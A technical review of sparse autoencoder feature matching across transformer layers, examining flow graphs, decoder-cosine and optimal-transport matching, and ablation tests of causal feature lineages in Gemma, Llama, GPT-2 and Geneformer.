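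The average predecessor would rarely be active by chance, since roughly 75 of 16,384 features fire on a typical token in the middle layers, which means the average feature is active on about 0.5% of tokens. But some features fire far more often, and the experiment doesn't control for firing rate. It also includes only tokens where the target is active, which leaves out those where the predecessor fires and the target doesn't. It therefore measures what Balcells and colleagues call necessity but not sufficiency, and a feature that fires on every token would have perfect necessity for every target.

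### Changes with depth, and the repeat on Llama

Laptev and colleagues divide Gemma's layers into three zones. The mix of groups is unsettled in layers 0 to 5, which they interpret as an early stage of concept formation, and fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. In layers 16 to 25, the "From RES" group grows, while "From MLP" rises briefly around layer 18 and then declines. They conclude that later layers create fewer new features and mostly pass on existing ones.

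This seems to contradict the GPT-2 result, where the later layers had the fewest passed-through features, but the two results come from different models and use different criteria. When a broad feature is followed by a narrow one, the pair fails the 0.95 correlation test but counts as "From RES" on every token where the narrow feature fires. Late layers that mainly specialise existing features would therefore produce both results.

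Repeating the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, with the Llama Scope SAEs, gave three similar zones, covering layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31. Laptev and colleagues suggest a connection with earlier work on neurons, which split models into the first 20%, the next 40% and the last 40% of their layers. Gemma's zones are close to that split, at 23%, 38% and 38% of its layers, but Llama's match it much less closely, at 28%, 25% and 47%.

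The sizes of the eight groups differed more between the models. In Llama, the groups were more even in size, many more attention predecessors were active, and the cosine scores separated the groups slightly less well. One possible reason is that the Llama SAEs were trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU. According to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), this conversion altered the activations so much that a search based on activity found almost no Llama Scope features for single tokens. A search based on decoder directions found 2,872 of them, and all of these fired on their token at least once, so the conversion did not silence them altogether. It could still have changed how often features fire, and therefore the group sizes.

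### Features from nowhere

In Gemma, the largest group of active features was "From nowhere", meaning that none of a feature's three nearest predecessors was active. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features fire sporadically, or that the matches are wrong.

A correctly matched feature may also fail to fire, because firing depends on the encoder, not the decoder direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a TopK SAE can learn a decoder column with the right direction but an encoder score that is almost always too low to make the top k. JumpReLU features don't compete in this way, but a high threshold can also keep them from firing. The target may also depend on a combination of features, a possibility that Droste and colleagues raised.

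Poor attention SAEs could account for another part of the group. If they miss what attention writes, a target that is active because of attention will seem to have no source. Laptev and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for why attention predecessors are so scarce in Gemma. In the main text, they suggest that poor SAE training may be the cause, but then take a somewhat similar pattern in Llama as evidence that the scarcity is a real property of both models. In an appendix, they report that attention groups are common in Llama and conclude that their Gemma attention SAEs were perhaps not trained well enough.

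The appendix is more convincing, since a scarcity that is absent in Llama can hardly be a shared property. Attention SAEs are also hard to train, for a known reason. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention outputs have an effective dimensionality of only about 60% of the full space, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. SAEs trained on such outputs tend to have many dead features, which never fire in 10 million tokens and so can't be active predecessors. But Wang and colleagues also found this problem in Llama Scope's attention SAEs, so dead features alone don't explain the contrast between Gemma and Llama. The two models also differ in architecture, and the obvious way to test whether the SAEs are the cause would be to train better attention SAEs for Gemma.

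### One feature in several groups

Laptev and colleagues found that the same feature can fall into different groups on different tokens. For example, they estimated a 0.45 probability that a feature from the "From ATT" group also appears in "From RES & ATT".

Thresholds alone can produce such changes. Suppose a target feature fires when the stream's component along its direction exceeds 4. Its residual and MLP predecessors have the same direction, with thresholds of 4 and 1 respectively, and attention adds nothing.

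| Already in the stream | Added by the MLP | Total | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | From RES |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | From MLP |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | From RES & MLP |
| 3.5 | 0.8 | 4.3 | From nowhere |

Both cosine scores equal 1 in every row, so a flow graph would show the same two edges each time. How often each row occurs depends on the text, so it cannot be determined from the weights alone. A fixed graph is therefore at best an average over inputs, and some of its edges may not apply to a particular token. Laptev and colleagues recommend estimating the most probable groups for each feature. That would require far more text than they used, since a feature with an average firing rate would fire only about 25 times in 5,000 tokens.

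*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* introduces a single SAE trained on the residual stream at all layers together, so features don't have to be matched between layers. Its features are similarly dependent on context, since individual features are active at different layers for different prompts.

Some links are more consistent across prompts. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a separate activity graph of Gemma 2 2B for each prompt, linking features in adjacent layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. The main group of features for China was identical in prompts about the country's capital and its currency. A high correlation within one short prompt is weak evidence of a link by itself, because two features that each fire only once, on the same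 token, have a correlation of exactly 1. But Deng and colleagues also discarded features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, and then tested the remaining groups by ablation.

### What joint activity can establish

The similarity of two features' directions does not determine whether they are active together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved this for two SAEs at the same point in a model in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* Two features can have a cosine similarity of 1 and never fire together, for instance if one fires for a concept in legal text and the other fires for it in scientific text. Two features with perpendicular directions can fire on exactly the same tokens. The relation that Laptev and colleagues found between scores and activity is therefore an empirical finding about trained dictionaries and does not follow from geometry alone.

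If features 9592 and 14548, the particle-physics pair at layers 23 and 24, fire on the same word, their joint activity doesn't show why. The earlier feature may have caused the later one to fire, or both layers may have responded to the word independently. The two SAEs may also have detected a single direction that passed unchanged through the residual stream. In that case, removing the direction at layer 23 would silence feature 14548, even though neither feature produced the other.

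Direction and activity together are more informative than either alone. The stream is a sum, so an active predecessor with strength $z_p$ and direction $d_p$ contributes

$$z_p\,(w_t\cdot d_p)$$

to the target's raw score, where $w_t$ is the target's encoder row. At a strength of 10, a dot product of 0.9 contributes 9 and a dot product of 0.15 contributes 1.5. If the target needs a score of 4 to fire, the first predecessor could activate it alone, provided nothing else in the stream cancels the contribution, while the second could not. Joint activity is therefore better evidence for a strong edge than for one near the lower cut-offs. Flow graphs use the target's decoder direction in place of $w_t$, however, so their scores only approximate this quantity.

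Balcells and colleagues ran a small test in which they removed earlier features and measured the change in later ones. The average effect rose with all four measures of joint activity, but the relation was weak, and weakest for Jaccard similarity. They removed only one feature at a time, so if two earlier features could each activate a later one on its own, neither would seem to have any effect.

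## Whether matches keep their meaning across many layers

A flow graph that runs from layer 24 back to layer 0 contains 24 matches in a row, and a single bad match can lead the rest of the path to the wrong features. Laptev and colleagues chain short matches because they expect direct comparisons between distant layers to work poorly. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) tested this in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* by comparing chained matches with direct ones, made by picking the most similar decoder direction at the distant layer and ignoring the layers in between. On GPT-2, the direct matches kept their meaning more often.

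### How the test works

Cao and colleagues sampled 100 features at a later layer and used each method to find their counterparts at an earlier layer, searching backwards as in a flow graph. They left out features that fired fewer than 30 times in their sample of text.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read the passages on which each feature fires most strongly and wrote a one-sentence caption. It then compared the captions for each pair of features and judged the features "similar", "maybe" or "different". Because the verdicts vary between runs, Cao and colleagues repeated the judging five times and reported the average percentage of pairs judged "similar".

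Cao and colleagues ran a second test, which does not depend on captions. If two features correspond, the earlier one should be able to replace the later one, so they made that substitution in the reconstruction of the later layer's vector. They measured how much of the real vector's variance the altered reconstruction explained, and how well the language model predicted text when it continued from that reconstruction.

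Cao and colleagues used different kinds of SAEs for the two models, and the difference matters a great deal. For GPT-2, they trained their own on the residual stream as it enters each layer. For Gemma 2 2B, they used the Gemma Scope SAEs for the MLP outputs.

### Comparing features by their contexts

Cao and colleagues also proposed an alternative to decoder cosine that describes a feature by the contexts that activate it. They argue that decoder directions from distant layers are hard to compare, because each SAE learned to reconstruct a different distribution of vectors, and that a single direction gives too little information about when a feature fires.

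For each feature, the method collects the 500 tokens with the highest activations and gives each token $t$ a weight proportional to its activation $a_t$:

$$w_t=\frac{a_t}{\sum_s a_s}$$

The weights add up to 1, so doubling all of a feature's activations changes nothing. This avoids the problem of scale that folding was meant to solve.

The method then represents every token, including those the earlier feature selected, by the model's internal vector at the later layer. Each feature becomes a weighted set of points in the same space, so the method doesn't have to compare directions from different layers.

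The distance between two clouds is the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if the weights were piles of sand. This is an optimal transport problem. If $c_{pq}$ is the distance between point $p$ in the first cloud and point $q$ in the second, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight moved between them, the distance between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$D(i,j)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,c_{pq}$$

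where the plan $\pi$ must use up all the weight in the first cloud and produce exactly the weights in the second.

For example, suppose the contexts lie on a line, and one feature fires equally at 0 and 10, a second only at 5, and a third equally at 1 and 9. All three have an average position of 5, so comparing averages can't distinguish them. Moving the first feature's weight onto the second's shifts all of it by 5, so the distance between them is 5. Moving it onto the third's shifts all of it by only 1, so the distance is 1 and the third feature is the better match for the first.

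Computing this for every pair of features would be slow, so the method first picks the 25 candidates with the nearest averages and solves the transport problem only for those.

Cao and colleagues also prove that sampling error cannot change a match if the gap between the best and second-best distances is more than twice the largest error in any distance. With distances of 1.0 and 1.3 and errors of at most 0.1, the best candidate's distance can rise to 1.1 and the second-best's can fall to 1.2, so the match stays the same. Errors of 0.2 could change it. Flow graphs have no comparable check, but it would be easy to record the gap between the best and second-best cosine similarities at each match, and a path with several near-ties deserves less trust.

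### Direct and chained matches

The table gives the percentage of pairs that the language model judged similar. It includes SAE Match, which compares folded decoder columns and can also match features directly or in a chain.

| Layers | Steps | Cosine, direct | Cosine, chained | SAE Match, direct | SAE Match, chained | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 to 6 | 1 | 66.2 | | 55.6 | | 68.2 |
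| GPT-2, 5 to 11 | 6 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 6.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 to 11 | 11 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 17.2 |
| Gemma, 12 to 13 | 1 | 20.4 | | 17.2 | | 58.6 |
| Gemma, 12 to 25 | 13 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 33.6 |
| Gemma, 0 to 25 | 25 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 34.8 |

On GPT-2, decoder cosine works well over one layer, almost as well as the context-based method. Over six layers, direct matches drop to 20.0% and chained ones to 7.8%. Chaining also does worse than direct matching in the other three GPT-2 comparisons, contrary to Laptev and colleagues' argument for chaining.

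On Gemma there is no clear pattern. Direct and chained cosine matches perform almost equally well from layer 12 to layer 25, and SAE Match performs better when chained.

Small differences in this table mean little. The reported error margins, mostly one to three points, cover only variation in the judge's scoring. If the true share were 20%, the share measured on 100 features would also vary by about four points from sample to sample. When Cao and colleagues reran their method on the same features with the same settings, the GPT-2 score for adjacent layers rose from 68.2% to 72.2%. The gap between 20.0% and 7.8% is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between 12.4% and 5.4% is weaker evidence.

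The comparison also favours the context-based method over decoder cosine, which doesn't use contexts. The context-based method matches features whose strongest contexts are alike, and the judge reads captions written from the strongest contexts.

The advantage also doesn't seem to come from optimal transport. Cao and colleagues tried a simpler version that compares only the average position of each cloud. It scored slightly lower on adjacent layers but about as well or better over long distances, with 39.6% against 33.6% from layer 12 to layer 25 of Gemma. Another variant kept only the strongest context for each feature. On adjacent layers, it still produced 37.6% similar pairs in Gemma, well above the 20.4% for decoder cosine, but only 51.8% in GPT-2, well below the 66.2% for cosine. So between adjacent layers, decoder directions contain a lot of information about meaning in GPT-2 and rather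 little in Gemma.

### Why the Gemma figures say little about lineages

The difference is most likely due to where the SAEs are placed. Directions tend to persist in the residual stream, whereas an MLP output is only what one block adds to it. The output of the MLP at layer 12 is not carried into the output of the MLP at layer 13, and there is no particular reason for the second block to write a direction that the first has already written.

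Flow graphs never match one MLP's features with another's, so the 20.4% on Gemma isn't a failure rate for flow-graph edges. The chained figures for Gemma also don't test a path that a flow graph would contain.

In the Gemma result, 58.6% of the sampled features at one MLP had a counterpart with a similar meaning at the previous MLP, by the judge's standard, but decoder cosine found such a counterpart for only 20.4%. Features at the two MLPs apparently respond to similar text but write different directions. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that this can happen, and it seems to happen often here.

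A different experiment by Cao and colleagues fits this explanation. They took sets of features from many layers that contribute to one prediction, sorted each set into groups of similar features, and had a language model caption a group from half of its members. The model then had to pick out the other half from a mixture with an equal number of features from outside the group, so guessing would be right about half the time. For sets of 50 features from GPT-2's residual stream, groups based on decoder cosine and groups based on contexts both scored 69%. For features from Gemma's MLP outputs, the context groups scored 60% and the cosine groups 52%, barely better than guessing.

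For Gemma's residual stream, the best evidence comes from the SAE Match experiments. Balagansky and colleagues matched features in layers 10, 12 and 20 with those in each later layer, then had a language model score the similarity of the matched features' Neuronpedia descriptions from 1 (different) to 3 (the same). The scores fell gradually, with substantial similarity for about five layers. Chained matches were adequate for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but were worse than direct matches over longer distances. This agrees with the GPT-2 results.

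By this standard, the particle-physics lineage is unusually stable. Its listed residual features all concern physics across 18 layers, from layer 24 back to layer 6. It illustrates well what a flow graph can find, but a typical path would probably change topic much sooner.

### Do the errors simply multiply?

There is a tempting explanation for the fall from 66.2% to 7.8%. Suppose that each step preserves meaning with probability 0.662, regardless of what happened at the other steps, and that a path never recovers after a wrong turn. The chance of surviving six steps is then

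$$0.662^6\approx 0.084$$

or 8.4%, which is very close to the observed 7.8%.

The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the same calculation predicts too low a figure everywhere else. Over the 11 steps from layer 0 to layer 11, it predicts 1.1%, but the observed figure is 5.4%. For SAE Match, it predicts 3.0% over six steps, compared with an observed 6.8%. On Gemma, it predicts $0.204^{13}$, or about one in a billion, compared with an observed 9.4%.

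All of these predictions are too low, which suggests that the judge rates some unrelated pairs as similar. This can easily happen with short captions, since two features described as firing on punctuation may have nothing else in common. Cao and colleagues don't report a score for random pairs, but the lowest score for any method in their results is 4.4%, so the rate of accidental agreement can't be much higher than that. They also matched each GPT-2 feature at layer 11 to the layer 0 feature with the largest estimated effect on it. A large effect doesn't guarantee a similar meaning, and 6.2% of those pairs passed.

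Suppose that 5% of unrelated pairs pass by accident. If $s$ is the share of paths that truly preserve meaning, the judge will report

$$s+0.05\,(1-s)$$

The one-step score of 66.2% then corresponds to a true rate of $(0.662-0.05)/0.95\approx 0.644$. Raising this to the sixth power gives 7.1%, and adding the accidental passes gives 11.8%. The table repeats the calculation for each chained GPT-2 result.

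| Method and layers | Simple multiplication | With 5% accidental agreement | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, 5 to 11 | 8.4% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Cosine, 0 to 11 | 1.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| SAE Match, 5 to 11 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| SAE Match, 0 to 11 | 0.2% | 5.1% | 6.0% |

The corrected model fits three of the four results well, and sampling error could explain the gap in the fourth, which used 100 features. But this only weakly supports the idea that errors are independent, because the 5% was chosen to fit the data and nearly all of the prediction for the two longest chains is accidental agreement. Any process that destroys most paths within 11 steps would fit those two chains just as well. On Gemma, the corrected model predicts 5.0% from layer 12 to layer 25, but the observed values are 9.4% and 11.2%.

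The calculation also assumes that all features are equally likely to be matched correctly, and that every step is as reliable as the one from layer 6 to layer 5, the only single step that Cao and colleagues measured on GPT-2. If two thirds of features matched correctly at every step and the rest never did, the one-step score would be about the same, but two thirds of the paths would stay correct over any number of steps. The observed collapse rules out this extreme case, but a small group of features could plausibly persist across many layers while most others are soon lost.

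### Wrong turns and real changes

A chained match that fails the caption test may still be correct. The test measures whether meaning stays the same, but a lineage is meant to show how a feature develops, and a concept may well develop out of something different. If layer 11 builds a sarcasm feature from earlier features for praise and for bad news, a method that correctly found those predecessors would score badly because their captions differ.

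Some change in meaning is inevitable in the GPT-2 comparison between layers 0 and 11. The SAE at layer 0 reads the residual stream before any attention or MLP block has acted, when each vector reflects only the token and its position, so a layer 11 feature that depends on the rest of the sentence cannot have a true equivalent there. Even the method based on contexts found a similar counterpart for only 17.2% of layer 11 features, and many of those features are presumably tied to particular words.

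Real change can't account for the whole loss, though. From layer 11 to layer 5, direct cosine matching found a similar feature for 20.0% of targets, and chaining did so for 7.8%. So for at least 12% of targets, layer 5 contained a feature that the judge considered similar, but the chain ended at a different one. The model might have dropped the concept and then rebuilt it in nearly the same direction, but a wrong match at an intermediate layer seems much more likely.

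Some wrong matches may come from the SAE dictionaries rather than the language model. If the SAE at layer 8 lacks a feature that the SAEs at layers 7 and 9 both have, the chain must pass through a substitute, and the next match starts from the substitute's direction. Matching layer 7 directly to layer 9 avoids this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related problem in comparing an SAE trained on a full dataset with one trained on part of it. Encoder and decoder weights can agree on the best counterpart for most features even when far fewer of the pairs are strongly aligned, so their agreement doesn't establish that a match is good.

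Direct matching, however, shows only the features at the two ends. One could also build the chain to see the intermediate steps, then check its far end against the direct match. If the two disagree, either at least one of them is wrong or the concept has more than one earlier feature that it plausibly came from.

### The replacement test

The replacement test hardly distinguishes between the methods, so it doesn't settle which matches are better, even though it avoids the judge's dependence on captions. For adjacent GPT-2 layers, the model's prediction loss (lower is better) was 3.774 with cosine matches, 3.775 with context matches and 3.776 with SAE Match. In each of the three Gemma comparisons, the best and worst methods differed by no more than 0.0003.

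The differences that do appear don't consistently favor chained or direct matches. From layer 0 to layer 11 of GPT-2, replacing features with their chained cosine matches gave a loss of 3.831, compared with 3.855 for direct matches, although the language model had judged more than twice as many of the direct matches similar. With SAE Match, direct matches gave the lower loss, at 3.833 compared with 3.911 for chained ones.

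Cao and colleagues take their method's competitive scores as a sign that it finds features with the same functional role, but the scores are too close together to support much of a conclusion. Any one feature is inactive on most tokens, so an average over all tokens may hide the effect of even a bad replacement. It would be more useful to report how many individual matches pass a test of their effect on the output, alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* suggests this for SAEs trained with different seeds.

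### Features that persist

Average scores hide large differences between features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* examines features that respond to one word and its variants, and directly compares how well they persist geometrically with how well they keep their meaning. In the paper, Cho, Wu and colleagues gave each matched pair of features a Z-score, which measures how far the similarity of their directions exceeds that of random pairs. They then used a model that turns sentences into vectors to measure how similar the features' Neuronpedia descriptions were.

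In GPT-2, pairs with a Z-score above 50 had an average description similarity of 0.682, compared with 0.157 for pairs below 5. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. Directions that persist strongly therefore tend to keep their meaning, which is the assumption behind flow graphs.

The result covers only the two ends of the range, and most edges in a flow graph probably lie between them. It is also hard to turn into a cut-off. Cosine similarities between random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so by that measure two identical directions would have a Z-score of only 28. The study must have used a narrower distribution of random pairs, so readers can't convert a Z-score of 50 into a cosine similarity to use elsewhere.

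The strongly persistent pairs are also unrepresentative. Cho and colleagues found that they were mostly features for proper names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", at layers 5 and 6. A name is about the easiest thing for a model to carry forward unchanged, and for a captioning model to describe the same way twice. A feature for gauge theory or for evidence presented in court can change more between layers.

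The same study shows that paths are especially unreliable in the earliest layers. In GPT-2, 86.8% of layer 0 features had no layer 1 feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. In Gemma the share was 82.8%, falling to 51.9% from layer 1 to layer 2 and under 5% in later layers. Features for single words carried over from layer 0 to layer 1 better than features that respond to many words, with average Z-scores of 10.7 and 4.0. Any path traced back to layer 0 has to cross this gap, so it is not very surprising that the particle-physics path starts with an unrelated feature for neglect or care in families.

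### Layers that share almost no directions

Features may not persist across layers even within a residual stream. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer, a transformer that takes the genes active in a cell as input, much as a language model takes words. Only 2–3% of features had a counterpart in the adjacent layer with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Of the 4,608 features at layer 0, 114 had such a counterpart at layer 1, 67 at layer 4, 10 at layer 8 and none from layer 12 onwards.

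The few features that lasted rarely matched a known biological category, such as a pathway or a cell process. Among layer 0 features, 59.6% of those found in at most three layers had a match, compared with 3.7% of those found in four to ten layers. Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at each layer instead of passing it along in fixed directions. This is nearly the reverse of the finding for names in GPT-2, but the two measures differ, since a feature can have a stable meaning that no biological database lists.

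For three pairs of layers five or six apart, 97.4% to 99.8% of features in the earlier layer still fired together with at least one feature in the later layer more than eight times as often as expected by chance. This threshold is easy to reach, because each feature has thousands of possible partners. Two rare features that each fire on 50 of the 500,000 positions would pass it if they fired on the same position just once.

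The 0.7 cut-off is stricter than those used in flow graphs, and more of Geneformer's features would have counterparts at 0.5 or 0.3. It is also unclear how much of the turnover comes from the model and how much from training the SAEs. Geneformer's layers do use different directions if its dictionaries are as stable under retraining as the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues studied. But if two SAEs trained on the same layer also shared only a few percent of their features, comparing layers would show almost nothing about how the model changes with depth.

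## What happens when a matched feature is removed

If feature 14548 at layer 24 is active because of feature 9592 at layer 23, removing feature 9592 from the residual stream should deactivate feature 14548. Laptev and colleagues ran this kind of test on thousands of features in Gemma 2 2B, and it is their main evidence that the edges of a flow graph are causal. But the similarity used to match features also largely determines the effect of removing a match, so a successful removal is weaker evidence than it seems.

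### The deactivation experiment

Laptev and colleagues took 35 web texts from FineWeb, picked five random tokens in each, and examined layers 6, 12 and 18. For each token at each layer, they sampled up to 25 active residual features as targets. This gave 13,106 targets out of a possible 13,125.

They left alone any target in the "From nowhere" group, which has no active matched predecessor. For the others, they removed active predecessors at that token only, reran the model, and checked whether the target still fired at the end of the layer. To change several features at once, they used a summed form of the rescaling formula:

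$$h \leftarrow h+(r-1)\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on the token, and $r=0$ again means full removal.

They compared four ways of choosing the predecessor:

- **Permutation:** the partner under one-to-one matching.
- **Top-1:** the feature with the highest decoder cosine, as in a flow graph.
- **Top-5:** all five nearest features, which count as an active predecessor if at least one of them fires.
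- **Random:** one of the five nearest, picked at random.

One metric was the success rate, the number of targets switched off divided by the number that had an active predecessor. The other was the activation change, $1-z_{\text{new}}/z_{\text{old}}$, which is 1 if the target's activation falls to zero and 0.4 if it falls from 10 to 6.

Removing the top-1 match switched off the target feature much more often than removing a randomly chosen feature did. Top-5 matching worked about as well as top-1 for MLP and attention predecessors. The two differed mainly when a residual predecessor was active together with one from a block. Residual predecessors had the most influence overall.

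Removing one predecessor weakened a target less when it had several active predecessors than when it had only one. In most cases, a target with several predecessors switched off only after all of them were removed. Even removing them all often failed, and many targets with no visible predecessor were about as likely to stay active as to switch off. Laptev and colleagues concluded that their method misses some of the causes of a target's activation.

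The success rates of the four methods are not strictly comparable, because the set of targets with an active predecessor differs by method. Top-5 finds many more of these targets, including some whose nearest match is inactive but whose fifth-nearest match is active. Those are probably harder to switch off, so top-5's success rate may underestimate how well it works.

### What the geometry predicts

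Let $p=w_t\cdot h+b_t$ be the target's raw score, where $w_t$ is its encoder vector, and let $\theta_t$ be its JumpReLU threshold. Removing a predecessor with activation $a$ and direction $d$ replaces $h$ by $h-a\,d$, so if nothing else changes, the new score is

$$p_{\text{new}}=w_t\cdot(h-a\,d)+b_t=p-a\,(w_t\cdot d)$$

The target switches off if the loss is at least as large as its margin above the threshold:

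$$a\,(w_t\cdot d)\ \ge\ p-\theta_t$$

Suppose the target has a raw score of 10 and a threshold of 4, and the predecessor has an activation of 8. For simplicity, let $w_t$ have length 1 and point along the target's decoder direction, so that $w_t\cdot d$ is the cosine similarity used for matching. The table shows the effect of lowering $r$ from 1 (no change) to 0 (full removal).

| $r$ | Score at cosine 0.9 | Activation change | Score at cosine 0.5 | Activation change |
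|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 8.2 | 0.18 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.36 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 | 0.54 | 7 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 2.8 (off) | 1 | 6 | 0.40 |

Removing the predecessor with a cosine of 0.9 switches the target off, while removing the one with a cosine of 0.5 leaves the target with 60% of its activation. The cutoff in this example is a cosine of 0.75, but it depends on how active the predecessor is and how far the target is above its threshold. If the predecessor's activation were 5 instead of 8, the target would stay on even at a cosine of 0.9, with a score of 5.5.

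This explains much of top-1's advantage over the random choice. Four of the five candidates have a lower decoder cosine than the top match, so removing them should reduce the target's score less on average. The result wasn't completely guaranteed, because matching uses the target's decoder direction while removal acts through its encoder vector. It shows that the two agree well enough for the nearest direction to be a useful choice, but one could largely check this from the SAE weights and the recorded activations.

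For MLP predecessors, the formula gives exactly the same result as rerunning the model with the feature removed. The MLP's output is the last thing a layer adds to the residual stream, so the model computes nothing between the removal and the target's SAE.

Residual predecessors are more informative, because the layer's attention and MLP blocks both run on the altered vector. If $\Delta_{\text{Attn}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{MLP}}$ are the resulting changes in their outputs, the new score is

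$$p_{\text{new}}=p-a\,(w_t\cdot d)+w_t\cdot(\Delta_{\text{Attn}}+\Delta_{\text{MLP}})$$

The last term contains everything the layer does in response. If the target becomes inactive, the layer didn't rebuild the concept from the rest of the stream, which is causal information about a "translated" feature. This term may also help explain why residual predecessors had the most influence. Removing one can affect the target both directly and through the blocks, whereas removing an MLP predecessor can affect it only directly.

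### Circuits or sums

Laptev and colleagues describe groups with several active predecessors as circuit-like, because removing one predecessor has less effect when others are active. Addition can produce the same pattern even if the predecessors don't interact. Suppose a residual and an MLP predecessor each contribute 4 to the target's score of 10, and the threshold is again 4. Removing either one leaves 6, so the target stays on, but removing both leaves 2, so it switches off.

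They similarly inferred that other causal pathways still carried information, because the activation change grew nonlinearly as $r$ fell through the values between 1 and 0. But a JumpReLU threshold is enough to produce a nonlinear curve. In the table, the activation change at a cosine of 0.9 rises in equal steps to 0.54 and then jumps to 1. Averaging over many targets that switch off at different values of $r$ would smooth these jumps into a curve. Other pathways may well exist, but the shape of the curve is weak evidence for them.

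When a residual predecessor was active together with one in the MLP or attention output, removing the residual one deactivated the other predecessor about as often as it deactivated the target. This is harder to explain by addition, because the other predecessor comes from the MLP or attention block's own computation, and it suggests that the block was using the residual feature. It is probably the experiment's best sign of influence beyond a shared direction, but it needs a control, since any removal of the same size might have disturbed the block.

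After removing an MLP predecessor, Laptev and colleagues found that some targets gained an active attention predecessor they hadn't had before. This should be impossible, because attention runs before the MLP in the same layer, so its output there can't depend on the removal. The researchers attributed these changes to sporadic behaviour and noted that such cases were uncommon. Small numerical differences between runs could have pushed features across their thresholds, or the procedure could be flawed. The frequency of these changes would be a useful estimate of the noise in the other results.

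### The missing controls

The random condition draws from the five nearest features, so it compares a close match with somewhat less close ones. It doesn't show what happens when one removes an equally large but unmatched feature. Other studies of SAE features include such a control. For example, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds other features in random order until the vector to be removed is about as long as the original one. This separates the effect of which features are removed from the effect of how much is removed.

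In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task given by examples in the prompt. Ablating nine other features with similar firing rates and strengths left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 trials. Without this matched control, one could suspect that removing any nine active features would ruin the task.

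For flow graphs, a control that removes an unrelated direction of equal size would be easy to beat. Such a direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the target, so removing it at a strength of 8 directly changes the score by less than 0.2. Beating this control would rule out general damage to the model as the explanation, but it would not show whether the matched feature matters for any reason other than its direction.

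A harder control would use an artificial direction $d'$ with the same direct effect on the target. If $\hat w$ is the target's encoder vector scaled to length 1, $c$ is its cosine with the real predecessor, and $u$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $\hat w$, then

$$d'=c\,\hat w+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,u$$

Removing $a\,d'$ directly lowers the target's score by exactly the same amount as removing the real predecessor. For an MLP predecessor, the two outcomes would have to be identical. For a residual predecessor, any difference would come from how the layer's blocks respond to the real feature, which is the part of the experiment that geometry does not determine.

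The experiment also tests only single edges. It removes a feature inside one layer and measures the effect at the end of the same layer, so it does not test longer paths such as the one from layer 6 to layer 24. The derivation suggests that removal would be less effective over longer paths. The stream is a running sum, so the direct effect of a removal on a distant target depends on the cosine between the two ends, not on the cosines of the steps between them. In the earlier example, where each step has a cosine of 0.9 and the turns are perpendicular, the end-to-end cosine falls to 0.73 after three steps, just below the 0.75 needed to switch off the target in the worked example. If a target further along still switched off, computation in the layers between would have to be carrying the effect, which would be good evidence for a lineage.

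*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* comes closer to such a test, using the same model and SAEs from the same suite. Cho and colleagues found that, at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing a single-word feature lowered the model's final score for that word more than removing random features of similar average strength did.

Cho and colleagues also followed the effects into later layers with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output step to an intermediate vector to see which word it makes most likely. At 25 of the 26 layers, the removal significantly changed this readout in at least one later layer. Early removals caused more total disruption in later layers, while late removals had more effect on the model's output. Removing a single feature can therefore have effects many layers later. But they measured words, not matched features, so they didn't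 test whether the effect follows the path a flow graph predicts.

### Why a target survives

A target that stays on after its predecessors are gone may simply have other sources. If $e$ is the part of the previous residual vector that the SAE didn't reconstruct, the target's score is

$$p=\sum_i a_i\,(w_t\cdot d_i)+w_t\cdot e+w_t\cdot(\mathrm{Attn}+\mathrm{MLP})+\text{constants}$$

The sum runs over every active feature in the previous dictionary, but a flow graph links the target to only one of them. Ten others with a cosine of 0.1 and a strength of 8 would together contribute another 8, enough to keep the target above its threshold of 4, even though none of them would look like a predecessor. Droste and colleagues raised this objection to nearest-direction matching, and the features that stay active after their match is removed are roughly what one would expect from it.

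The unexplained part $e$, which ablation leaves in the stream, is also a possible source. Researchers normally keep it because deleting it would damage the model in ways unrelated to the feature. But it can be large compared with a single feature. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, for example, SAEs at one layer of the image model DINOv2 left 4.5% of the variance unexplained, with 76 features active on an average token. If the features' contributions were equally strong and perpendicular, $e$ would be almost twice as long as each of them. How much $e$ contributes to a particular target depends on its direction, which can vary from token to token.

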